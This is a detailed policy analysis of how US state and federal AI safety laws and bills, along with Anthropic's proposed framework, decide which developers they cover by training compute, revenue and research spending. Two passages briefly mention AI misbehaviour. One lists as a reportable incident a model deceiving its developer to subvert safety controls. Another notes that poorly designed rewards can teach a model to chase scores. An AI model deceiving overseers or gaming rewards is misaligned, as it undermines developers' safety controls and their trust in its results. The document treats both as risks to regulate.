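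According to Rep. Lori Trahan's summary, the bill places more duties on larger developers. All frontier developers publish reports on new models and report critical safety incidents. Large ones also write a framework, pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it, and register with the government. Only very large ones have to hire a licensed verification organization. The Commerce Department can suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, whichever frontier developer built it. That seems sensible, since a company's revenue has no bearing on whether the government should stop such a model.

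### Anthropic's framework and the bill that followed

Anthropic (2026) proposed a single set of duties in its Advanced AI Framework that June. They would apply only to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue threshold would rise with inflation. A developer that qualifies would have to meet every duty, including a public risk report at least every six months, regular outside evaluation and a security program that covers its whole development environment.

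The compute threshold is ten times lower than in the other American laws and bills, and the company condition makes that workable. The models above 10^25 operations that Epoch AI had identified by mid-2025 came from only 12 developers, and a revenue or spending condition would exclude some of them. The lower threshold mostly adds smaller models from rich companies. It also allows for improvements in training methods that reduce the compute a model needs.

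Because the company condition uses the word "or", it also covers a laboratory that spends heavily before it has anything to sell. Counting only AI revenue avoids penalizing an old company for the size of its other businesses, but the framework doesn't define "AI revenue". An advertising company that uses a language model to choose which advertisements to show could argue for counting either much or little of its income. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the proposal, which would cover Anthropic and its largest rivals but exempt the smaller companies that buy from them.

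In October 2026, a draft bill based on the framework leaked. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill's compute threshold is also 10^25. It is unconfirmed whether the bill keeps the framework's company condition. Baker Botts attributes the revenue and spending figures to the framework and doesn't give a company condition for the bill. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. That objection would be odd if the bill covered only companies with $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

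The condition probably survived in the bill, though Sacks's complaint is a reason for doubt. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the bill represented the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reprints a statement by Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, who called the bill a translation of the framework into legislative language but added that it left out some of what Anthropic would like to see in law. thezvi also collected a reaction from Alex Bores, one of the bill's critics, who said that it closely matched the framework. Bores was looking for differences between the two, and dropping the condition would have been a large one because it would greatly widen the law.

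### The triggers compared

The table shows the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July and the RAISE Act as amended. A company in a higher tier also has the duties of the lower one.

| Law or proposal | Training compute | Company figure | Money counted | How the conditions combine | Who may change the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315: all frontier developers | Over 10^26 | None | None | Compute alone | As in the next three rows |
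| SB 53 (California): large | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million | Gross revenue with affiliates, previous calendar year | Compute **and** revenue | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| RAISE Act (New York): large | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million | Gross revenue, as in California | Compute **and** revenue | Legislature; an agency can make rules under the act |
| SB 315 (Illinois): large | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million | Gross revenue, as in California | Compute **and** revenue | Legislature |
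| Great American AI Act draft: frontier developer | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million | Gross revenue with affiliates, previous calendar year | Compute **and** revenue | Congress; the sponsors say the Commerce Secretary could too |
| Great American AI Act draft: large | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million | Same | Compute **and** revenue | Same |
| FRONTIER Act: all frontier developers | Over 10^26 | None | None | Compute alone | Congress; a Commerce official could raise the figure |
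| FRONTIER Act: large | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million; at least $1 billion | Gross revenue; AI development spending; both with affiliates over 36 months | Compute **and** revenue **and** spending | Same, for all three figures |
| FRONTIER Act: very large | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion; at least $10 billion | Same | Compute **and** revenue **and** spending | Same |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million; over $1 billion | Yearly AI revenue; yearly AI research spending | Compute **and** (revenue **or** spending) | An agency would review the criteria every year |
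| Anthropic's draft bill | Over 10^25 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Apparently only Congress |

Three imaginary companies show how much the differences matter. The first is a laboratory that has spent $1.3 billion of its investors' money in the past year, has earned $20 million since it opened and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act would impose only their lighter duties on it, the Great American AI Act draft would impose none, and Anthropic's framework would impose all of its duties.

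The second is an industrial company with $8 billion in annual revenue. It spends $200 million a year on AI, earns $50 million a year from it and has trained one model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The three states and the Great American AI Act draft would treat it as a large developer. The FRONTIER Act would give it the lighter duties, because its AI spending over three years comes to only $600 million. Anthropic's framework would exempt it.

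Only Anthropic's framework would cover the third company, which earns $700 million a year from a chatbot that runs on its own model, trained with 4 × 10^25 operations.

For a law about catastrophes, the first company seems to need a safety plan most, because it has the largest model of the three and by far the largest AI program relative to its other work. A revenue test treats it most lightly. Testing spending instead would fix that, but the FRONTIER Act requires a company to meet both tests, so the first company still falls outside the large tier because it has no customers.

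### Who can change the thresholds

California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions. "Frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of AI development, and "large frontier developer" should cover frontier developers with ample resources. The department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and follow a federal definition where that fits the purposes of the California law. It must also weigh how early a developer can tell that the law will cover it, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check the result.

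Planned compute and last year's revenue do well on timing and simplicity. They can be hard for outsiders to check, because many developers keep training compute secret and private companies often don't publish revenue. A capability test would do badly on timing, so the department is unlikely to recommend one as the sole trigger.

The department can only advise the legislature. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators replaced that power with the yearly report, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. New York's law lets an agency make rules, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, but a general rulemaking power doesn't normally let an agency replace a number the legislature wrote into a statute. The Forum mentions no such provision for Illinois in its comparison.

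Descriptions of the Great American AI Act draft differ on the Commerce Secretary's power to make rules. According to the Forum, the director of CAISI would make yearly recommendations, starting by January 2028, and the Secretary could make rules to carry out the law. But *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, states that the Secretary could use rules to update key statutory definitions, which would be a much stronger power.

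The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years, and an increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule. The aim is to set each threshold so that it covers the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others, taking account of better algorithms and cheaper hardware.

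That aim conflicts with the limit on the Under Secretary's power. If better algorithms make dangerous models possible below 10^26 operations, the threshold should fall, but the Under Secretary could only keep it or raise it. The limit protects small companies from an official who wants to regulate everyone, which may have helped the bill attract sponsors from both parties. But the bill would also bar states from adding their own duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting, so they couldn't use such duties to cover dangerous models below the threshold.

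Anthropic's framework would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year, with input from companies, academics and civil society. It also suggests adding a capability threshold later, because dangerous models may eventually need less compute. The draft bill seems to drop most of this flexibility. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom thezvi quotes, called the rulemaking powers it grants "almost nonexistent". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the bill would also override state frontier laws, he concludes that stronger rules would require another act of Congress. The 10^25 threshold may be similarly hard to change.

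## Whether training compute still picks out the most capable models

All the American laws and bills compared above include a compute threshold, so none of them covers a developer whose models all stay below it. The threshold works only if models trained with more compute are usually better and the best models are above it. If every developer learned to train equally good models with a tenth of the compute, the largest training run would still produce the best model, but a threshold of 10^26 might cover nobody. Events since 2024 have weakened both the link between compute and capability and the threshold's coverage of the best models.

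### The o1 models

Training compute became a less reliable guide to the best language models in September 2024, when OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 and a smaller, cheaper version, o1-mini. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) scores these and other models on a single scale of ability, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. With its reasoning effort set to high, o1-mini scored 2.16. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before o1, scored 1.77, and GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, scored 2.09.

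Ho and colleagues found that these scores predict fairly well how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need for it:

task length = e^(3.69 × capability score − 4.58)

By this formula, o1-mini could handle tasks about four times as long as GPT-4o could.

Pretraining explains almost none of the improvement from GPT-4o to o1. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, compares models' pretraining loss with their ability after all training. Developers measure this loss before any reinforcement learning, and lower is better. The table gives Kaplan's figures as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index.

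| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text, so losses can only be compared between models from the same company. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, yet o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3. A limit on pretraining loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3, and a limit on training compute would probably have done the same.

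Counting reinforcement learning as well would have made little difference at the time. Observers' highest estimate in mid-2025 was that post-training made up 20 percent of total training compute, which would have added only a quarter to the compute used for pretraining.

Compute and capability diverged again in the summer of 2025 with GPT-5, which scored 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, well above GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, although every earlier GPT model had used far more than its predecessor. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed OpenAI itself had judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* concludes from OpenAI's published loss figures that nearly all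 the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

### Inference and distillation

Some of o1's advantage came from the computation it used to answer, which a training threshold doesn't count. A model with one trillion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^12 operations for each token it generates. If an operator lets it use 50 million tokens on one task, the task takes 10^20 operations, a millionth of a training threshold of 10^26. Yet in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, models given 50 million tokens could reliably complete tasks about seven times as long as they could with 2.5 million.

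An operator has to pay for the extra inference on every task, which limits how many people can use a model this way. This offers little protection against a single well-funded attacker with one valuable target.

A regulator can't correct for this by multiplying training compute by a fixed factor, because the newer methods help much more on some tasks than on others. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. But in a separate analysis, it found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine learning test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, possibly because developers' recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such constrained conditions.

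Distillation is another way to gain ability below a compute threshold, and it has helped Chinese developers stay close to American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. Distillation accounts for only part of this difference. Followers also copy efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proved, and train on the same reinforcement learning tasks for less money, so ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. The ability of a follower's model thus depends partly on compute that someone else paid for, which a count of the follower's own operations would leave out.

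### Anthropic's disclosure

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were below the threshold of 10^26 operations, Kaplan disclosed, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that many used considerably less compute, and that people tend to overestimate how much the company's models need. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification from McCandlish that the totals include post-training, and therefore reinforcement learning.

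Kaplan attributes the low totals to algorithmic progress, or better methods that get more capability from the same compute. He also expects the gap to persist. He argues that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on one training run, even without deliberately slowing down.

"Most" allows exceptions, which may include the strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 operations, and thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. He guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5, were below the threshold. If he is right, the threshold would still have covered Anthropic's flagship models since the spring, but would have missed several that were close to the frontier when they came out.

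Anthropic has an interest in this disclosure, which supports the 10^25 threshold it has been requesting since June. But a regulator with access to the company's training records could check the claim quickly.

### What this means under a 10^26 law

Frontier-developer status under California's SB 53 has no end date, so the law still covers Anthropic if at least one Claude model used more than 10^26 operations in training, as "most" implies. But many of the law's duties apply only to models above that threshold.

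A company with $2 billion in revenue might train model A with 1.5 × 10^26 operations in the spring. By autumn, using better methods, it trains model B from scratch with 7 × 10^25 operations, and B is better than A at everything, including finding flaws in software. The company must publish a report when it releases A and must cover A in its safety framework, but neither duty extends to B. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists, among the incidents a developer must report, a frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert safety controls. Read literally, that covers deception by A but not by B. The company would still need an internal channel for employees to raise safety concerns, since that duty applies to the company itself.

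Whether B counts as a frontier model depends on how the company made it. If the company had continued training A instead of starting again, B would be a frontier model too, because SB 53 counts later training together with the original run, so B's total would include A's operations. Fable 5.2 may be an example, since Nesov guesses that it is Fable 5 with more training. If the company had distilled B from A, A's operations would not count toward B's total. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting on its newest models would therefore do better to make them by distillation than by fine-tuning, though the choice has no obvious bearing on how dangerous the models are.

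A new company that had trained only B would have no duties under SB 53, however much it earned. Under the EU's AI Act, both companies would have to notify the European Commission about B, whose training compute is seven times the EU's threshold. The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules for new models have the same gap as SB 53, and that gap would be harder to close because the official in charge of the compute threshold could raise it but not lower it.

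The gap is simple to fix for a developer that is already covered. A legislature could keep 10^26 as the trigger and extend the duties to all the company's advanced models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's intermediate design would allow. A narrower version could add only models that match or beat the company's own frontier models on the tests it already runs, which would cover B without requiring a report on every small chatbot. Neither version would cover the new company, because that would require a lower threshold or a different trigger.

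California has an early chance to consider this when its Department of Technology gives its first yearly advice on the law's definitions. The state also published broad recommendations for AI safety legislation on November 18, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

### How quickly training becomes more efficient

How long a compute threshold stays useful depends on how fast training methods improve. Researchers measure this improvement, called algorithmic efficiency, by the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a study of image classification in which the compute needed halved every nine months, falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

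Language models are harder to study because no single test stays useful for long. The best models soon get nearly everything right on a benchmark, and older models all score close to zero on newer ones. Ho and colleagues therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, then fitted the Epoch index's S-shaped formula to the rest.

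Neither a model's release date nor its training compute enters that calculation. This is important, because a scale that assumed a relationship between compute and ability couldn't show how the relationship was changing. Once they had measured ability separately, they could estimate how the compute needed for a given score fell over time. Their figure is about sixfold a year, which is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. As a formula:

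compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ 6^t

The table applies it to an ability that takes 10^26 operations today, alongside the slower rate from image classification.

| Years from now | Compute needed at sixfold a year | Compute needed at 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^24 |

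At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for an ability falls from 10^26 operations to 10^25 in about 15 months. At the slower rate, this takes two and a half years. Either way, a fixed threshold that covers every model with a given dangerous ability will start to miss new models with that ability soon after legislators set it.

The sixfold figure is an average over many kinds of task, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Claude models, for instance, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores would suggest, and worse on one that involves images.

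Efficiency gains also don't necessarily push the best models below the threshold. A developer with a better method can train last year's model with a sixth of the compute, or use the same compute to train a much better model. If the richest developers mostly choose the better model, the frontier stays above 10^26 while older abilities spread to models trained with less compute, below the threshold. A law meant to give early warning of new abilities would then still work, but one meant to control a specific danger, such as help with a biological weapon, would not. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that developers have used efficiency gains in both ways.

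### Whether more compute explains faster progress

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that more training compute was not the main reason progress sped up, so a compute threshold would miss the main cause. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR spent about eleven weeks interviewing researchers and examining internal data, including training compute figures and the scores of unreleased models.

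METR found a twofold speedup (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times) relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, according to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI systems doing AI research, so growth in training compute can explain at most a minority of it.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the details could help other developers move faster. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much faster AI was making the company's research.

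AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a laboratory with more chips can run more systems and more experiments. METR's finding is therefore much stronger evidence against measuring the compute in a single training run than against measuring a company's total compute use.

### Replacing or adjusting the compute test

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories set common limits partly by pretraining loss. Using loss would account for some of the progress that a compute count misses, because a better pretraining method lowers the loss even if the compute stays the same. Developers can also measure the loss before reinforcement learning begins. Its main defect is that it doesn't reflect gains from later training, as the table of OpenAI's models shows.

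Kaplan adds that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) falls at the end of training. Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, but a developer would risk losing business if it made its finished model do worse on a broad set of benchmarks. He also warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push laboratories toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Loss therefore seems better suited to forecasting than to deciding whom a law covers.

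Compute remains a useful criterion. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. Very large training runs haven't ended. Transformer attributed the 2025 pause to a shortage of chips and to cheaper ways of improving models, and reported that Epoch's researchers expected pretraining to grow again. Anthropic has postponed its next large pretraining run by at least six weeks, and Nesov guesses that the run will use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. If that guess is right, a law with a threshold of 10^26 operations would easily cover the model.

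Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover many of the models that a 10^26 law misses. Sacks, attacking Anthropic's draft bill, asked whether 10^25 was "still the frontier", as 24/7 Wall St. reports. Most developers at that level are not at the frontier. But some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were probably trained with between 10^25 and 10^26, so a law that used compute to cover them would also cover many ordinary models trained with similar amounts. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the lower threshold covers about three times as many models at the end of 2026. A company condition can exempt the start-ups that develop some of these models. At the sixfold rate, though, the same abilities would be available below the new threshold too after only about 15 months.

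Legislators could instead count all the compute a company uses for AI research and training in a year. Transformer's figures for OpenAI show how far that total can exceed the compute used in any single run. One estimate put the company's stock at around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and another put the share used for inference at 44 percent. If all the chips were H100s running at 40 percent of peak, they would perform about 6 × 10^27 operations in a year, leaving about 3.5 × 10^27 for research and training. A company of that size could keep every training run below 10^26 and still use 35 times that amount in total.

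A threshold of 10^27 operations a year would cover such a company whether it used them for one huge model, for thousands of experiments or for a large model that it distilled into smaller ones. At the chip prices used earlier, that much compute would cost between about $0.7 billion and $1.3 billion, close to the $1 billion in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text. The threshold would in effect be a company test measured in operations instead of dollars. At least some companies have the necessary records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how they allocate their compute, and includes a snapshot of the company's own figures.

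The hardest part of writing such a rule would be separating research from inference. When a company's AI agents design experiments and write training code, the computation they use is technically inference, but in practice it is research. If the law excluded it, the official total could shrink even as AI did more of the research. An annual total also doesn't identify which of a company's models are dangerous, so the law would still need another way to choose which models require a report.

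## How company tests cover firms that build no frontier model

A yearly threshold for a company's total research compute could cover a firm that uses its chips to rank videos or predict the weather. Tests based on revenue, research budgets or chip purchases have the same weakness, because they measure a company's size and many large companies have never tried to build a frontier model. The number of these companies that a law covers depends on which figure it uses and how it defines that figure.

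### What each figure counts

Gross revenue is the crudest measure, because most of a large company's revenue usually has nothing to do with AI. A retailer with $50 billion in sales passes a $500 million threshold even if it spends nothing on AI. Raising the threshold to $20 billion wouldn't help, because it would still cover the retailer but would exempt an AI laboratory that earned $5 billion.

Counting only AI revenue excludes grocery sales but still covers companies that sell access to other firms' models. Suppose a start-up sells a coding assistant for $700 million a year and pays $500 million of that to the laboratory whose model it uses. The start-up passes a $500 million threshold without having trained a model, and the $500 million it pays is counted again as the laboratory's revenue. A law could subtract payments to model suppliers, which would leave the start-up with $200 million.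 Or it could count only sales of models that the company trained itself, but it would then need a rule for fine-tuned models.

A test based on AI research spending can cover carmakers that work on self-driving, drug companies that model proteins, and social networks that use AI to choose what people see. Defining the research by its technique won't exclude them. The algorithms behind an Instagram feed are large transformers, the kind of neural network that also powers chatbots, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Outside estimates suggest that Meta split its AI chips about equally between frontier AI and recommendation in mid-2025. The difference between frontier models and recommendation models is their purpose, so the definition has to include purpose.

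Even a test based on compute spending, which seems more closely tied to frontier development, could cover firms that build no frontier model, because most of the world's AI chips may be used for other work. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the AI compute operating at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to smaller language-model developers, recommendation systems, and models for biology, robotics, images and sound.

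Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave firmer figures for the five developers in September. It measures computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The world total is less certain because nobody knows exactly how long buyers take to install new chips. About 12 million H100-equivalents were operating if installation takes two quarters, or about 16 million if it takes one.

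| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share of 12 million | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 15% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 13% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 10% | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 8% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 5% | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | 51% | 38% |

"Less than half" is therefore likely but not certain, especially since the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta could each be off by more than half a million chips.

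The share has probably risen since. Epoch expected OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple their compute in 2026 while the world total tripled. If that happens, and the other three developers grow at the same rate as the world total, the five will be using between 44 and 59 percent of the total by the end of the year. Compute outside the five would also grow, from between 6 and 10 million H100-equivalents to between 15 and 27 million. A fixed threshold would therefore cover more companies outside the five each year, even as the five took a larger share.

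About 80,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak would reach a threshold of 10^27 operations a year. At the end of 2025, the compute outside the five laboratories was enough for at least 70 companies to reach that threshold. The number of companies that do is surely much lower, because a few firms hold most of the chips and much of the work is inference, which a test of research compute would leave out.

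Cloud companies are the clearest case of a company test covering too many firms. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. OpenAI rents compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes. A test that counted spending on chips would cover Oracle and CoreWeave as if they were developers. If it also counted rent, it would count the same chips twice, once for the owner and once for the renter.

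The law could instead assign each chip to whoever decides what it computes. SpaceXAI, for example, agreed in 2026 to rent its whole Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic. Under this rule, the site's roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents would count toward Anthropic's total rather than SpaceXAI's.

### The bank and the retailer

An imaginary bank earns $40 billion a year and spends $1.5 billion on AI: $450 million on access to other companies' models, $700 million on its own systems for detecting fraud and scoring loans, and $350 million on adapting open-weight language models to its staff's work.

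The imaginary retailer has $50 billion in revenue and spends $60 million a year on AI. Its main project is a shopping assistant, which it made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1-405B on a billion tokens of product descriptions and customer messages. By the usual formula, the fine-tuning took

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 × 10^21 operations

which is about 40,000 times less than 10^26.

| Test | Bank | Retailer |
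|---|---|---|
| Over $1 billion of AI spending of any kind | Covered ($1.5 billion) | Exempt ($60 million) |
| Over $1 billion of AI research of any kind | Covered ($1.05 billion) | Exempt |
| Over $1 billion of research on general-purpose AI | Exempt (at most $350 million) | Exempt |
| Over $500 million in gross revenue | Covered | Covered |
| A model above 10^26 operations, and over $500 million in gross revenue | Exempt | Exempt |

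The first three tests have the same threshold, but they define spending differently, so the amount the bank must count toward it falls from $1.5 billion to at most $350 million. Whether the retailer is covered depends on whether the test uses revenue or spending.

The combined test exempts both companies even if the definition of spending is loose. The bank has spent $3.15 billion by the FRONTIER Act's broad three-year count, three times the bill's threshold for a large frontier developer, so only the compute condition exempts it. The law firm McGuireWoods similarly told clients that the frontier requirements in the earlier Great American AI Act draft would not apply to most companies that merely use AI. It also thought many organizations were overestimating how much the draft would affect them.

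A combined test can still cover the wrong firms if both of its conditions are loose. Anthropic's framework covers firms that develop models "requiring more than" 10^25 operations, and Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 to train the model that the retailer fine-tuned. If Meta's operations counted toward the fine-tuned version, the retailer would meet the compute condition. It might also meet the revenue condition, because the framework doesn't define which revenue counts. If shoppers made 2 percent of their purchases through the assistant, someone could argue that the retailer's AI revenue was $1 billion, twice the threshold. A law about biological weapons isn't meant to cover such a retailer, and a definition that counted only the sale of AI products would exclude it.

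### The Carnegie definition, phrase by phrase

Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote their definition of covered research to exclude firms like the bank. The definition starts with "any activity intended to develop or train" advanced AI models. The $450 million the bank pays for access doesn't count, because using a finished model isn't developing one.

This phrase helps a cloud company less. OpenAI trains models on chips that Oracle supplies, and the definition doesn't specify whose models the activity must develop. On a broad reading, the money Oracle spent building a data center for OpenAI would count as spending on covered research. Legislators could prevent this by counting only work on models that the company or its affiliates will control.

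The definition's phrases about technique and data exclude very little. It applies "particularly" to deep neural networks, so other methods can count. The data can be natural language "or other modalities", which would include video from a car's cameras and perhaps records of shoppers' clicks.

The definition excludes most firms because it requires research to aim at a model with both broad abilities and human-level adaptability or reasoning. Research that fails either requirement is outside the definition. Self-driving software may adapt to traffic as well as a human driver does, but it is too narrow because it only drives. A protein model may surpass every biologist at one task and still fail on breadth. The bank's fraud and loan systems are also too narrow, which removes another $700 million.

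Because the aim can be "express or foreseeable", a laboratory can't escape the law by calling its general chatbot a customer-service tool. But the word "foreseeable" makes it unclear whether the law covers firms that adapt general models. A bank that adapts a language model to answer questions about mortgages can foresee that the model will also write poems and computer code, although the model could do both before the bank acquired it. A court would have to decide whether the bank was "enabling" those abilities or merely leaving them in place.

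The answer makes no difference at $350 million, which is far below the threshold, but it would matter if the bank spent $1.1 billion on the same work. A bank that trained a language model from scratch on a broad collection of text would have a much weaker argument, because its own work would have created the model's general abilities.

It is hard to tell how many companies' coverage depends on this wording, because company accounts usually give one total for research and development, without a separate figure for AI. Tesla is a plausible candidate, since 24/7 Wall St. reported in October 2026 that record spending on robots and AI compute was driving up its capital expenditure. Its self-driving research would fall outside the definition. Research on a robot meant to follow spoken instructions and do whatever job its owner chose might fall within it, though a court might doubt that physical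 chores such as folding laundry are "intellectual" tasks.

Oracle spends enough for the question to matter. It was one of five companies whose capital expenditure totaled $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). But capital expenditure includes buildings and chips, which accountants don't normally record as research when a company buys them. The sample statute refers only to money "spent" on covered research and doesn't specify how to count a chip that a company buys this year and uses for five years.

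### David Sacks's objection

Sacks attacked Anthropic's draft bill in a post on October 17, 2026. He said some of its ideas might be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

David Sacks has a narrow view of which companies are at the frontier. In a September post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that they had a "duopoly" on frontier intelligence and that their competitors "aren't even at the frontier". By that standard, a rule that covered Google DeepMind would be too broad, although Google DeepMind probably had about as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. None of the frontier laws or bills aims to cover only two companies. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he has reason to worry more about wrongly covering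 a start-up than about missing one.

Anthropic's main public response to critics of the draft didn't address his point. In the statement, which thezvi reprinted, Anthony Cimino answered what he saw as the four main criticisms, which concerned the override of state laws, the power to block models, the amount of harm that counts as catastrophic, and whether the draft reflected that summer's incidents. Anthropic's closest reply came a year earlier, after Sacks accused the company in October 2025 of harming start-ups through state regulation. Co-founder Jack Clark answered that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", as reported in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

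Sacks's prediction is reasonable if the draft bill dropped the framework's company condition, but whether it did is unconfirmed. The threshold of 10^25 operations already covers firms well behind the frontier. On the price trend described earlier, a training run of that size will cost less than $2 million by the end of 2028, which most serious AI start-ups could afford.

If the bill kept the condition, a start-up with $20 million in revenue and a modest research budget would remain exempt however cheap training became. Established software companies would be more likely to be covered. For example, a firm might earn $700 million a year from design software, of which $35 million now comes from AI features. If it put AI into every product by 2030, all $700 million could count as AI-derived. The revenue threshold rises with inflation, but at 3 percent a year it would reach only about $563 million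 by then. The law would therefore cover the firm if it also trained a model with slightly more than 10^25 operations, even if the largest training runs had kept growing fourfold a year and were using about 256 times as much compute as in 2026.

The problem Sacks describes therefore develops mainly over time. As chips get cheaper, the compute threshold stops excluding ordinary companies. Nearly all the exclusion then depends on the revenue condition, which excludes fewer companies as they add AI to everything they sell. The spending condition is less of a concern because few software companies will spend $1 billion a year on AI research, although the framework adjusts only the revenue figure for inflation.

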